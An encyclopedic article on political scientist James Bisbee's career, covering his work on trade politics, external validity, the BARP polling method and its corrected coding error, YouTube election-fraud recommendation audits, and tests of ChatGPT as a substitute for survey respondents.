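# James Bisbee: career and research from New York University to Vanderbilt

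## Education, academic posts and collaborators

James Bisbee is a political scientist at Vanderbilt University who studies public opinion and methods for measuring it. Much of Bisbee's recent work concerns large language models such as ChatGPT. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT to answer survey questions as people with given characteristics. Its average answers were close to those in a real survey of American voters, but the answers varied too little and often misrepresented the differences between groups. Bisbee has since worked with Arthur Spirling of Princeton on whether statistical corrections can fix the mistakes weaker models make when labelling text.

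This work belongs to political methodology, the branch of political science that develops and tests ways to measure politics and draw inferences about it. Few people in the field work only on methods, and Bisbee came to it through the study of international trade.

### Degrees and posts

Bisbee received a BA with honors in economics and political science from Trinity College in 2005, according to a curriculum vitae from about 2022. Bisbee taught at an English-language academy in Seoul from 2005 to 2007, then coordinated projects for the design consultancy DEGW in New York until 2010, and returned to the academy that year. In 2012 Bisbee worked in Seoul as an analyst at the Database Center for North Korean Human Rights. In 2013 Bisbee completed an MA in international economics at SAIS, the Johns Hopkins school of international affairs, and won its prize for best economics student. The same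 year Bisbee worked in Washington as an analyst at the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies.

Bisbee completed a doctorate in political science at New York University (NYU) in 2019. Bisbee spent three semesters of it on a fellowship at NYU's Washington site and was a teaching assistant for a course on risk modelling at SAIS. At NYU, Bisbee assisted on courses in American politics and constitutional law, and on a PhD course in causal inference, the methods for telling whether one thing causes another or is only correlated with it. Bisbee used those methods in nearly everything published afterwards.

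Bisbee then spent a year, from 2019 to 2020, as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton's Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance. The center aims to build a community of scholars and students interested in globalization and international governance, according to Princeton University's *Centers & Programs*. It opened in 2005 under the political scientist Helen Milner, with a conference on how firms, workers and policymakers were responding to economic integration, The Daily Princetonian reported in *WWS Center to promote study of globalization* (2005). Bisbee was studying broadly the same subject in 2019. In the summer of 2020, Bisbee also taught a graduate course in international political economy at Columbia University.

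In 2020 Bisbee moved into a different line of work, returning to NYU as a postdoctoral researcher at its Center for Social Media and Politics, which studies how the digital information environment shapes politics. According to the center's *About* page, it began in 2012 as a laboratory on social media and political participation and became a center in 2019 with support from the Knight Foundation. Its staff run experiments, analyze very large datasets, build software for other researchers and brief policymakers. Much of this work is computational social science, which uses computing to study how people behave through large digital records such as posts, links and viewing histories.

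Vanderbilt hired Bisbee as an assistant professor of political science in 2022, one of 74 new faculty members that year. According to Vanderbilt University's *Welcoming Our New Faculty* (2022), Bisbee studies how individuals adjust their political beliefs and behaviors to their information environments. Bisbee also joined the university's Data Science Institute, which connects data specialists with researchers from other disciplines and trains students in computational and statistical methods. In the first year, Bisbee taught data science at the institute and international political economy, an older interest, in the political science department.

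In November 2025, Vanderbilt University's *James Bisbee* profile still listed him as an assistant professor with a faculty affiliation at the institute. He has also kept his connection to NYU, where the Center for Social Media and Politics' *James Bisbee* page listed him as a faculty research affiliate as of March 2026, with joint papers up to 2025.

### Trade, development targets and political economy

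Political economy is the study of how economic interests shape politics and how political institutions shape economic policy. Bisbee's closest collaborators in the field were B. Peter Rosendorff of NYU and James Vreeland of Princeton. In 2019, the three published an article with James Hollyer on the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for poor countries to reach by 2015. One target was that every child should complete primary school. A government with a fixed budget can improve its score on that target by shifting money to primary schools from areas that aren't scored, such as secondary schools. The four argued that this substitution should be strongest where governments are least accountable to their citizens. If they are right, a rising score can overstate how much a country's schooling has improved.

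In another 2019 article, Bisbee, Layna Mosley, Thomas Pepinsky and Rosendorff examined the backlash against globalization. Its title, "Decompensating Domestically", refers to an old bargain in which governments keep voters' support for open markets by compensating those who lose from them, for instance through unemployment insurance. Bisbee and Rosendorff returned to anti-globalization sentiment in a working paper on economically insecure people. With Thomas Keating of the US Treasury, Bisbee studied people who favor protection even though they gain from trade. Bisbee also wrote with Vreeland and Ryan Weldzius about political divisions and exposure to the global financial crisis, and with Hye Young You, then at NYU, about how electoral conditions influence where companies place their subsidiaries.

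Of Bisbee's work on trade, the solo paper "What You See Out Your Back Door" (2019) leads most directly to the later research. It examines how political beliefs respond to local trade shocks. Bisbee told Wolf (2022), a writer for Vanderbilt's news service, that this line of research links beliefs about free trade to "hyper-local trade-related layoffs". That link is hard to establish because places with many layoffs differ from other places in many other ways. Their residents may be older or have less schooling, and either might explain their views on trade.

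The usual tool for this problem is regression. Its main result is the coefficient, which is the estimated difference in an outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one characteristic, holding the others fixed. In an invented example, people rate free trade from 0 to 100, and the coefficient on local layoffs is −3 for every hundred jobs lost. Of two people of the same age, schooling and party, the one whose area lost a hundred more jobs would on average rate free trade three points lower. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether the layoffs caused the gap.

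A dataset can have the right average but a badly wrong regression coefficient, because the coefficient, unlike the average, depends on differences between people. This is much of the problem with using ChatGPT in place of survey respondents.

### External validity and the move to online data

Two of Bisbee's earliest publications, both from 2017, are about external validity, which is whether a finding from one group or setting holds in another. For the first, Bisbee worked with Rajeev Dehejia, Cristian Pop-Eleches and Cyrus Samii on a well-known natural experiment in labor economics. Parents whose first two children are both boys or both girls are somewhat more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is close to random, economists can compare these families with families that have one of each to estimate how an additional child affects a mother's paid work.

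The estimate describes only the mothers whose decision was influenced by the sexes of their children, in the country and year of the data. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. Bisbee and his three co-authors repeated the analysis on census samples from many countries and years, then used the results from some settings to predict the result in another. The predictions were reasonably good when the team had enough settings and those settings resembled the target. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a study from one country in another, but it comes from a single question for which dozens of countries have comparable census data, and most questions in politics lack such data.

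Bisbee wrote the second 2017 article with Jennifer Larson, then also at NYU, and it took up the same question online. Political scientists have many theories about how people's social ties affect what they do, for example whether they join a protest. Ties on social media are far easier to record than friendships, so researchers had begun to test the theories on online data, mostly assuming that online ties resemble offline ones. Bisbee and Larson collected both kinds from the same people and found the relationships strongly similar, even though they were often with different people. Six years later the two, by then colleagues at Vanderbilt, submitted the ChatGPT paper. Both projects compare an easily collected digital source with the harder-to-measure thing it stands in for.

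Kevin Munger joined Bisbee and Larson for "#polisci Twitter" (2020), a descriptive study of how political scientists used Twitter in 2019. Munger, who studies online media, has argued for more descriptive research, and he and Bisbee later took part in a large study of this kind on political YouTube. In "The Vibes are Off" (2024), Bisbee and Munger tracked academics in several social sciences after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and found that they had become less active on the platform. The 2020 study therefore recorded political scientists' use of Twitter close to its peak.

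Bisbee's research was increasingly centered on public opinion, and two papers in 2021 drew on the COVID-19 pandemic. Bisbee and Dan Honig used the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries to test whether anxiety moves voters toward familiar, mainstream candidates, because the virus reached some places before they voted and others after. With Diana Da In Lee of Columbia, Bisbee studied whether people kept their distance from one another in response to local outbreaks or to elite cues, the signals party leaders send about what to think. A 2022 article with Jan Zilinsky addressed a problem that affects all research on local conditions. People judge the economy partly by what they see nearby, but findings can change depending on whether a researcher defines "nearby" as a neighborhood or a county.

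Bisbee also worked alone on a new version of poststratification, which estimates opinion for each type of person and then averages the estimates, weighting each by that type's share of the population. In another solo paper, from 2019, Bisbee showed an early interest in text, comparing politicians' speeches with testimony at congressional hearings using a measure called word mover's distance. The method places every word at a point in a mathematical space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculates how far the words of one document would have to move to match those of the other. Two texts can therefore score as close even if they share hardly any words.

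### The NYU and Vanderbilt teams

The papers on YouTube's recommendations came out of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Bisbee worked on them with the center's co-directors, Joshua Tucker and Jonathan Nagler, and with Richard Bonneau and Megan Brown. Angela Lai worked with them on a method for estimating the political leaning of videos. Tucker, a professor of politics, also directs NYU's center for the study of Russia, according to his CV (Tucker, 2025). Nagler works on voting and elections and is a past president of the Society for Political Methodology, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *Jonathan Nagler* page. Bonneau came from systems biology, where researchers infer networks of interacting genes from large datasets, and was among the faculty who created NYU's Center for Data Science.

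Bisbee wrote the ChatGPT paper with four colleagues in Vanderbilt's political science department, Joshua Clinton, Cassy Dorff, Brenton Kenkel and Larson. They submitted it on 2 May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the end of Bisbee's first academic year at Vanderbilt. According to ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, Clinton led a task force on how surveys performed in the 2020 election cycle, when polls underestimated support for Donald Trump. He therefore knew in detail how surveys of real people go wrong, which is useful in judging whether to replace them.

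Bisbee has tested two uses of LLMs, survey simulation and annotation. In annotation, a model reads documents and sorts them into categories, which researchers used to pay assistants to do. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a chapter on the state of the field, lists both uses among the six main applications of LLMs in political science. Bisbee also worked on annotation by people in a 2025 article with the NYU group on whether coders label social media posts better when they see the images as well as the text.

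Bisbee collaborates with Arthur Spirling on machine annotation. Columbia University's *Arthur Spirling* biography lists Spirling's specialties as political methodology and legislative behavior, with an interest in treating texts as data. Spirling left Harvard in 2015 and taught at NYU before moving to Princeton, so the two overlapped in New York while Bisbee was a doctoral student. Their joint work was on the 14 March 2025 program of the Likert Symposium, a University of Michigan meeting devoted that year to language models in social research. In their slides for the symposium, *No Big Deal*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) considered how much harm a weaker model does when researchers cannot use the best one available, and whether they can correct for it afterwards.

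## Methods for thin data and the YouTube audits

Before ChatGPT's release, much of Bisbee's work on methods was about drawing conclusions about people whom the available data covers poorly or not at all, and measuring the error in those conclusions. Political scientists often face this problem. A careful study of mothers in one country doesn't show a government elsewhere what to expect from mothers there, and a national poll of 1,500 Americans reaches two or three people in Wyoming.

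### Predicting one country's result from others

Mothers with three children work for pay less than mothers with two, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of a third child, because women who expect low wages may both work less and choose larger families. In 1998, the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans introduced a natural experiment that gets around this problem by using the sexes of the first two children. It works because many American parents want at least one boy and one girl.

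The estimate is one difference divided by another. In an invented example, 40% of mothers whose first two children are the same sex have a third, against 34% of mothers with one of each. In the first group 57.0% work, and in the second 57.6%. The difference in work is −0.6 points and the difference in third children is 6 points, and −0.6 divided by 6 is −0.1. For mothers who had a third child because of the sexes of the first two, that child cut the chance of working by 10 percentage points. The calculation holds only if the sexes of the first two children affect the mother's work solely through the third child. It would be wrong if, say, two girls cost less to raise than a girl and a boy because they can share clothes and a bedroom, and the saving let some mothers stay at home.

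Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues (2017), in *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, repeated this calculation in 139 censuses, each from one country in one year, and predicted each result from the others. Mothers in one country may be younger or have much less schooling than mothers in another, and an average of the other results would ignore this. The researchers therefore used a method that Angrist had proposed with Iván Fernández-Val. It estimates the effect separately for mothers with different characteristics, then averages those effects using the mix of mothers in the target country. The method assumes that mothers with the same census characteristics respond alike wherever they live. This is a strong assumption, because childcare and custom also affect whether a mother of three goes back to work, and a census records neither.

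The predictions were close enough for the team to conclude that, at least for this question, "there is hope for external validity".

*From Local to Global*, an earlier paper by Bisbee's three co-authors (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015), directly studied how the children's sexes affect births and work, without dividing one effect by the other. As more censuses were added, the prediction error steadily approached zero when they picked the most suitable comparison for each target, but not when they pooled all the available evidence indiscriminately. Even with the selected comparisons, the error was still meaningful relative to the size of the effect. A government deciding whether to rely on foreign studies or pay for its own should therefore care less about how many studies exist than about whether any come from a similar place.

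### Whether online ties resemble offline ones

Bisbee and Larson (2017) compared online ties with offline ones in *Testing Social Science Network Theories with Online Network Data*. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly asked each one to name several "online" or "offline" contacts. These ranged from an acquaintance they dealt with less than once a month to a friend they dealt with every week. Because the wording was random, any difference in the later answers should come from the kind of contact people had in mind.

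Participants answered questions that gave 17 measures of each relationship. They said whom they would ask for job leads, whom they would tell first about a death in the family, and whose politics were closest to their own. They also seated their contacts around a table at an imaginary wedding, divided an imaginary $100 between themselves and their contacts, and said whether they would join a protest if a contact phoned and asked.

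Bisbee and Larson compared the 17 measures between the two groups and checked whether each measure predicted generosity equally well in both. In a stricter test, they fitted statistical models to the online answers, used them to predict the offline ones, and compared the errors with those from 1,000 random splits of the same data. If online ties worked differently from offline ones, a model fitted to the online answers should make larger errors than one fitted to a random half of the data.

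These tests found a difference between the two kinds of tie on only one of the 17 measures. People wanted to spend more time with their online contacts than with their offline ones. Seventeen comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will produce about one false difference by chance, but this difference also met a much stricter threshold.

Finding no difference could also mean that respondents had overlooked the word "online", so Bisbee and Larson asked them how often and where they dealt with each contact. Compared with the offline group, the online group met most of their contacts less often in person and dealt with most of them more often on social networks, so the groups had evidently named different people.

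The use of imaginary money is a weaker part of the design, though the answers resembled those in experiments with real cash. About 24% of participants kept the whole $100, compared with 26% in the best-known early experiment. Participants gave away 46% on average, which is high compared with laboratory experiments, but people in those experiments usually divide the money with strangers.

Bisbee and Larson limited their causal claims to Mechanical Turk workers, an unusually online group. About 43% belonged to an online community beyond the ordinary social networks, usually a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. The survey was meant to justify the use of online datasets, but its participants named contacts who came to mind, while a Twitter download includes every account a person follows, many of which they would never think to name. The result therefore supports online data better when researchers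 can identify the real relationships than when they have only raw lists of followers.

### Estimating state opinion from a national poll

A national poll can be accurate for the country but nearly useless for a small state, and polling all 50 states separately is expensive. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP, or "Mister P") estimates opinion in each state from the national poll in two steps.

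The first step is a model that predicts how a person will answer from who they are and where they live. The standard version, which Goplerud (2023), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, sets out, is roughly:

chance of a "yes" = logistic(baseline + age + education + gender and race + state + region + a × Republican vote share + b × Evangelical and Mormon share)

The terms from age to region adjust the total up or down for the person's group. The last two terms describe the state, with a and b estimated from the data, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. "Multilevel" refers to how the model treats the group adjustments. It assumes that the adjustments for the 50 states cluster around zero, and it moves a state's adjustment far from zero only if the answers of many respondents there support doing so. The estimate for Wyoming, which has three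 respondents, therefore relies mostly on answers from similar people elsewhere and on the state's voting record and religion, while the estimate for California, which has 150, gives much more weight to the Californians' own answers.

The second step is poststratification. The researcher divides the state's population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and takes the number of people in each from the census. The model supplies an estimate for every cell, including those in which the poll reached nobody. The weighted average is then:

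state estimate = sum of (cell size × cell estimate) ÷ total population

Suppose an invented state has one million adults, of whom 300,000 are graduates and 700,000 are not. If the model estimates that 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a policy, that makes 180,000 plus 280,000 supporters, or 46% of adults. If half the poll's respondents in that state were graduates, a simple average of the two groups would have given 50%. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not the estimates for each group. If graduates who answer polls like the policy more than graduates who don't, both the 60% and the 46% are wrong.

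In "BARP" (2019), Bisbee kept the second step and replaced the first. The standard model is additive, so it makes the same adjustment for a degree at every age. If a degree makes young people more favorable to the policy and older people less favorable, the two effects roughly cancel, and the model estimates almost no effect of education. A researcher can add a term for the combination of age and education, but has to think of it first.

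Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART, look for such combinations automatically. A regression tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50 or have a degree, and assigns a number to each final group. BART adds up the numbers from many small trees, each of which accounts for a little of what the others leave unexplained. The "Bayesian" part is the starting assumptions, which keep each tree small so that no single one fits the quirks of the poll. The method also draws many plausible versions of the whole set of trees, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain an estimate is. Bisbee and Larson had already used BART in their survey to check that chance differences between the online and offline groups weren't hiding an effect.

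Bisbee tested the combination, BARP, on 89 policy questions from very large American surveys. These surveys had enough respondents for the average answer in each state to serve as the true figure. Bisbee drew much smaller samples, used BARP and standard MRP to estimate state opinion from them, and compared the estimates with the true figures. The 2019 article reported errors around 20 to 30% smaller for BARP than for standard MRP.

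Most of that improvement came from a mistake. Max Goplerud, a political scientist then at the University of Pittsburgh, found that Bisbee's code hadn't sorted the data before calculating the MRP predictions. This added random noise to MRP's estimates but not to BARP's. The two agreed on the cause and wrote the correction together. In *BARP*, Goplerud and Bisbee (2022) describe the corrected comparison as "much more of a toss-up".

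Goplerud's article shows the size of the change. The figures below are the percentage by which each model's average error exceeded BART's, so a positive number means BART did better.

| Sample size | MRP with the coding error | MRP corrected | MRP with combinations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 26.3 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| 6,000 | 35.2 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 10,000 | 44.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

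In the first column of results, BART's apparent lead grew with the sample size, which is odd in hindsight because more data should help both methods. This probably happened because larger samples reduced BART's error but couldn't remove the noise that the code kept adding to MRP's.

The last column shows Goplerud's second objection, which would hold even without the coding error. He argues that comparing BART with a model that has no combinations is unfair, because researchers can add them. They had mostly avoided these "deep" models because they took hours to run, but Goplerud found a fast approximation that fits a deep model to data from 10,000 respondents in about 30 seconds. Across the sample sizes, deep MRP beat BART between 45 and 55% of the time, so the two performed about equally well. Goplerud thinks the main gain from machine learning comes from combining several methods, and that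 deep MRP should get a large weight among them.

The 2019 paper's surviving claims are fairly modest. With BART, researchers still don't have to guess which combinations matter, and they lose no accuracy. The corrected results still show BARP losing less accuracy than MRP when a state has few respondents, which is when help is most needed, but a different test by Goplerud found little difference between them. Bisbee re-examined the software that other researchers use for BARP and confirmed that the error had not affected recent work relying on it.

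### What YouTube recommended to real users

The YouTube studies faced a different kind of data shortage. YouTube shows people billions of recommendations, but outsiders can't see them, and they vary depending on who is watching.

Researchers commonly studied YouTube's recommendations in two ways. They could collect real people's viewing histories, but these mix what YouTube suggested with what each person chose. Or they could use automated accounts, which click as instructed but have no history of their own. YouTube bases its recommendations on what users have watched, which channels they subscribe to and other information it has about them, so an empty account doesn't receive the recommendations a person would. Some researchers give automated accounts an artificial history, but it isn't clear how closely this imitates a real one.

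Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, examined whether, in the weeks around the 2020 election, YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to the people most inclined to believe in it. They recruited American YouTube users through Facebook advertisements, had them install a browser extension that copied the recommendations on each page, and told them where to click. Participants logged in to their own accounts, so YouTube treated them as it normally would.

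The researchers randomly assigned each participant a starting video from a list of 15 political and 9 nonpolitical ones. They also randomly assigned a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, which the participant followed for 20 steps regardless of what the video was. This kept people who suspected fraud from seeking out videos about it. The extension recorded about 410 recommendations per person and showed whether people had followed their rule. The researchers dropped those who hadn't, which left 338 of the 361 participants for the questions about fraud and 331 for those about the outcome.

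After the clicking task, participants took a survey in which they rated their concern about fraudulent ballots, uncounted valid ballots, voting by non-citizens and foreign interference, each from 0 to 100. From 4 November, they also said who they thought had won and whether the result was legitimate.

To find the fraud videos, the team ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, on the videos' titles, descriptions and tags. One of its 150 topics was full of terms such as "voter fraud", "recount" and "Giuliani". The researchers added up how strongly each person's recommendations matched that topic, so the "number of fraud videos" in the results is an expected number rather than a hand count. They then related this number to skepticism with a regression that compared people who took part in the same week, started from the same video and followed the same clicking rule.

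Participants least concerned about fraudulent ballots saw about 4 such recommendations, and the most concerned saw about 12 out of 410, or only 3%. The team labelled 6,006 videos by hand and found 147 that endorsed Donald Trump's claims, 208 that reported them neutrally and 380 that refuted them. The rest were irrelevant. Even the most concerned participants were recommended more refutations than endorsements, although they saw relatively more endorsements than others did.

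The researchers left party, age and education out of the main regression. YouTube can't observe users' beliefs about ballots and can only infer their interests from things like viewing history and demographics, so holding those fixed would remove the information that personalizes the recommendations. When the team added demographic controls, the association shrank but persisted. It also persisted among participants who shared their viewing histories.

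It is harder to say how much of this the algorithm caused. Random clicking rules out the effect of choices made during the session, but not of the years of choices behind each account. A person who subscribed to a conservative news channel in 2018 would have seen more fraud videos in November 2020 because the channel was making more of them. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from YouTube promoting the videos. They also expect that skeptics would have found such videos without recommendations.

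The other weakness is that the study used a convenience sample of people who responded to the advertisements. Most were Democrats, and the sample was younger and better educated than the country. It included few Trump supporters who doubted the result, the group of most interest. The team argues that the true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the one they measured. That may be right, but a small group of unusual skeptics could bias the estimate in either direction. Worry about foreign interference was among the strongest predictors of fraud recommendations, while believing that Trump should contest the result did not predict them. Many Democrats in 2020 feared Russian interference, so some of the "skeptics" may have been anxious liberals who followed election news closely.

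Bisbee and the other researchers warned against concluding that YouTube had "pushed skeptics over the edge". They measured what appeared on participants' screens, not whether it changed their minds, and had no reason to think that any participant went to Washington on 6 January 2021. Participants took the survey after clicking through YouTube, so the videos could have caused their skepticism. But they spent little time on each page, and the researchers found no sign of such an effect.

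A companion study by the same NYU group looked at the political leaning of YouTube's recommendations in general. Following the recommendations led users to a mildly narrower range of political videos, but most users did not go down a "rabbit hole" toward extremist content. The two findings are compatible because a tripling of one small topic barely changes an average across everything YouTube recommends. Bisbee and colleagues therefore argue for studying particular issues as well as overall ideology. They also note that partisan segregation in news audiences is far greater on cable television than online.

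YouTube began removing false claims about the election on 8 December 2020, the last day of the survey period, and took down roughly 8,000 channels. Links on Twitter to election-fraud videos fell sharply afterwards. The researchers labelled their videos in 2021, so they probably missed some of the worst. However, missing videos made up only about 2% of the recommendations and weren't more common among skeptics.

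## Testing ChatGPT as a substitute for survey respondents

Bisbee and colleagues open their article on ChatGPT with familiar complaints about polls: fewer people respond, each interview costs more, and confidence in the results has fallen. One remedy was better weighting, including Bisbee's own BARP. Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed a more radical one in "Out of One, Many" (2023). They gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, the backgrounds of real survey respondents and had it answer as those people. They concluded that these "silicon samples," as they called them, reflected much of the complexity of human attitudes.

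The Vanderbilt team says it initially started the project because of the rush of interest from researchers and the public after ChatGPT's release. The team collected its first answers in April 2023, shortly before submitting the paper. Bisbee led the analyses of ChatGPT, and Brenton Kenkel led those of Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model that researchers can download and run themselves.

### Building the synthetic respondents

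The human answers came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. The team used its feeling thermometers, questions in which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The team wrote a matching persona for each of 7,530 people in the 2016 and 2020 ANES surveys. A prompt might tell ChatGPT to answer as a 45-year-old married Hispanic woman in 2020 with a bachelor's degree and an income of $80,000, a slightly conservative registered Independent who sometimes followed politics. The team asked ChatGPT to rate 16 groups from each persona's point of view, using only the political knowledge that person would have. They repeated this 30 times per person, producing 3,614,400 responses. The main comparison uses only the 11 groups that ANES covered in those years.

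Argyle's team had instead written out a mock interview for the model to continue. Bisbee and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf model a plain instruction because journalists, politicians and most academics would probably do the same. They considered their test easy because ChatGPT's training text leans toward America, ANES is among the best-known surveys of American opinion, and both survey years fell before the training data ended. The results were often worse when they tried other questions and countries.

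### Accurate averages, too little disagreement

Every synthetic average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups ranked in nearly the same order from coldest to warmest. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's answers are, is about 20 points on some of these questions, so an average could be 15 points off and still fall within that range.

ChatGPT's answers varied much less than people's, especially about racial and religious groups. If half the public rated a group at 40 and half at 80, for example, while every synthetic respondent rated it at 60, the averages would match, but the synthetic data would suggest that everyone agrees. Averaging the 30 answers for each persona would have artificially narrowed the spread, so the team used only one answer per persona to measure it, but the spread was still too narrow.

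The synthetic respondents were also too partisan, which the averages did not show. Synthetic Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. Synthetic Republicans were too extreme as well, particularly Black Republicans. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. People exaggerate polarization when they guess others' opinions, and "You are a Democrat" may produce something closer to a guess about Democrats than a Democrat's answer. When the team changed the prompt to "I am a...", the exaggeration shrank, but the ratings became less accurate overall.

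These errors matter even to a researcher who only wants synthetic data for planning a real survey. Suppose the researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012, when the average gap was 47.4 points. The survey should have a 99% chance of detecting an increase if there is one. The number of people needed is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

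The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 2.33 to a 99% chance of detection. In the human data the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the required sample is (4.29 × 31.4 ÷ 7.8)², or about 300 people. In ChatGPT's answers the gap had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1, which reduces the required sample to about 31. Bisbee and colleagues report 33 in their text and 35 in their table, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion.

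The narrow spread cuts the required sample by a factor of nearly four, and the inflated effect by a further factor of about 2.6. By the same formula, a researcher who trusted ChatGPT and interviewed 31 real people would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the real increase.

### Wrong relationships between characteristics and opinions

Political scientists usually care less about the average rating than about who gives high or low ones. To compare the regression coefficients, the team put both kinds of answer into one equation:

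rating = baseline + γ × synthetic + β × characteristics + λ × (synthetic × characteristics)

"Synthetic" is 1 for an answer from ChatGPT and 0 for one from a person. β is the coefficient among real people, and λ is the difference between ChatGPT's coefficient and β. If ChatGPT's answers had reproduced the human coefficients exactly, every λ would be zero.

The team ran 22 regressions, one for each of 11 groups in each of two years. Forty-eight percent of the coefficients differed significantly between ChatGPT's answers and the human survey, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The sign was reversed in 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients. A researcher relying on ChatGPT might then report, for example, that older people feel warmer toward a group when they actually feel colder.

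With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48% probably overstates how often a researcher would reach a different conclusion. The reversals are more serious, although some may involve relationships that were already weak. ChatGPT did best on ideology. It got the direction of party differences right but made them too large, and it did much worse on the other characteristics.

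The team then tried prompts with less information. Personas with only political characteristics produced about the same errors as the full personas, while those with only demographic characteristics produced much larger errors for the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. This limits the method's use with poststratification, because the census counts people by age, race and education but not by party or ideology. A researcher would first need a survey to find out how many conservatives there are in each demographic group.

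### The same prompt three months later

The team ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the default version of the model on 25 June, between the second and third runs.

The June answers differed slightly from April's, by no more than random variation would explain. The July answers were clearly less extreme. The line relating the two sets was:

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

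A group that ChatGPT had rated at 0 in April would on average get 19 in July, while one it had rated at 100 would get 94. OpenAI might have trained the model to avoid expressing hostility, or added new text to its training data. Bisbee and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the company didn't disclose what it had changed.

The original version was available only until September 2023, so nobody can now repeat the main analysis on the same model. An open model avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy. Arthur Spirling argued in *Nature* that year that scientists should prefer such models, but running one at the time required scarce, expensive chips and more programming skill than using ChatGPT.

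Better technology wouldn't remove all of the team's objections. Polls let the public check those in power, and they track how opinions change. A model trained on old text could make old opinions look current. Surveys have errors too, so ChatGPT might be closer to the truth than ANES, but the team considers this untestable without a better survey than ANES, which costs $14 million.

### The case for simulation

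Later researchers have drawn different lessons from the paper. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) write in an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, that later work has generally cited the paper as an example of how well LLMs reproduce overall public opinion, which is the paper's one favorable result. For instance, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) cite it in *Emulating Public Opinion* among evidence they call "mixed but promising". But "generally" may be too strong, because even some supporters of simulation cite the paper for its warnings.

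Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are among those supporters. They accept that LLMs produce too narrow a range of political opinions, but consider this one of several tractable problems. They suggest giving the model much more information about each person, training it on social science data, or asking it to predict people's answers as an expert would instead of playing a role.

The best evidence that models can stand in for survey respondents is strong but has limits. In one study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model, which predicted that person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. But each simulation required interviewing a real person for one to two hours, so this would hardly make polling cheaper. In another study of 70 experiments, GPT-4 predicted how strongly each treatment would affect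 people, scoring 91% on an adjusted measure of correlation. Laypeople scored 84%, so much of what GPT-4 got right was fairly easy to guess.

Anthis and colleagues believe simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, including estimating the size of an effect before running the full study. The sample-size example is a direct argument against using them to estimate effect sizes. Plausible answers may be enough to show that a question is confusing, but choosing a sample size requires accurate estimates of both the effect and the spread of answers. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that LLM predictions of experimental effects correlate strongly with the real effects but are systematically too large. A researcher who used those predictions to choose a sample size would recruit too few people.

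Another approach is to measure ChatGPT's errors and allow for them. Tan and Zrnic (2026) did this in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, using the ChatGPT answers Bisbee's team had collected. When they treated the answers as real, the confidence intervals (ranges that should contain the true average) were narrow and missed the ANES averages. They then measured ChatGPT's errors on 33 similar averages from an earlier wave of the survey and used those errors to widen the intervals.

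In an invented example, ChatGPT's average is 60, with a range of 59 to 61, and nine in ten of the earlier errors were 12 points or less. Extending the range by 12 points on each side makes it 47 to 73. In the real test, the adjusted ranges contained the human averages about 85% of the time, as intended.

The method works only if errors on the new question resemble errors on the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for the next wave of the same survey, but less so for a new issue. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Julien Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs' errors vary unpredictably by topic, a pattern they called "machine bias". Researchers still need human surveys to measure the errors, and if the errors are large, the corrected range may be too wide to be useful.

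### Tests of newer models

Bisbee's team tested models from 2023. LLMs have improved greatly since then, but much less at simulating survey respondents. Shor and colleagues compared LLM answers with those of more than 17,000 Americans on 30 policy questions from 2021. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the Vanderbilt study, matched 69.9% of individual answers, and GPT-5 mini matched 70.5%. The table gives each model's median error, in percentage points, in estimating support for a policy.

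| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash was off by 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans but did well overall, probably because its errors for the two parties often canceled out. Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party stereotypes across all the issues. The exaggerated partisanship seen in 2023 therefore persists, at least in these models, which are mostly companies' cheaper versions.

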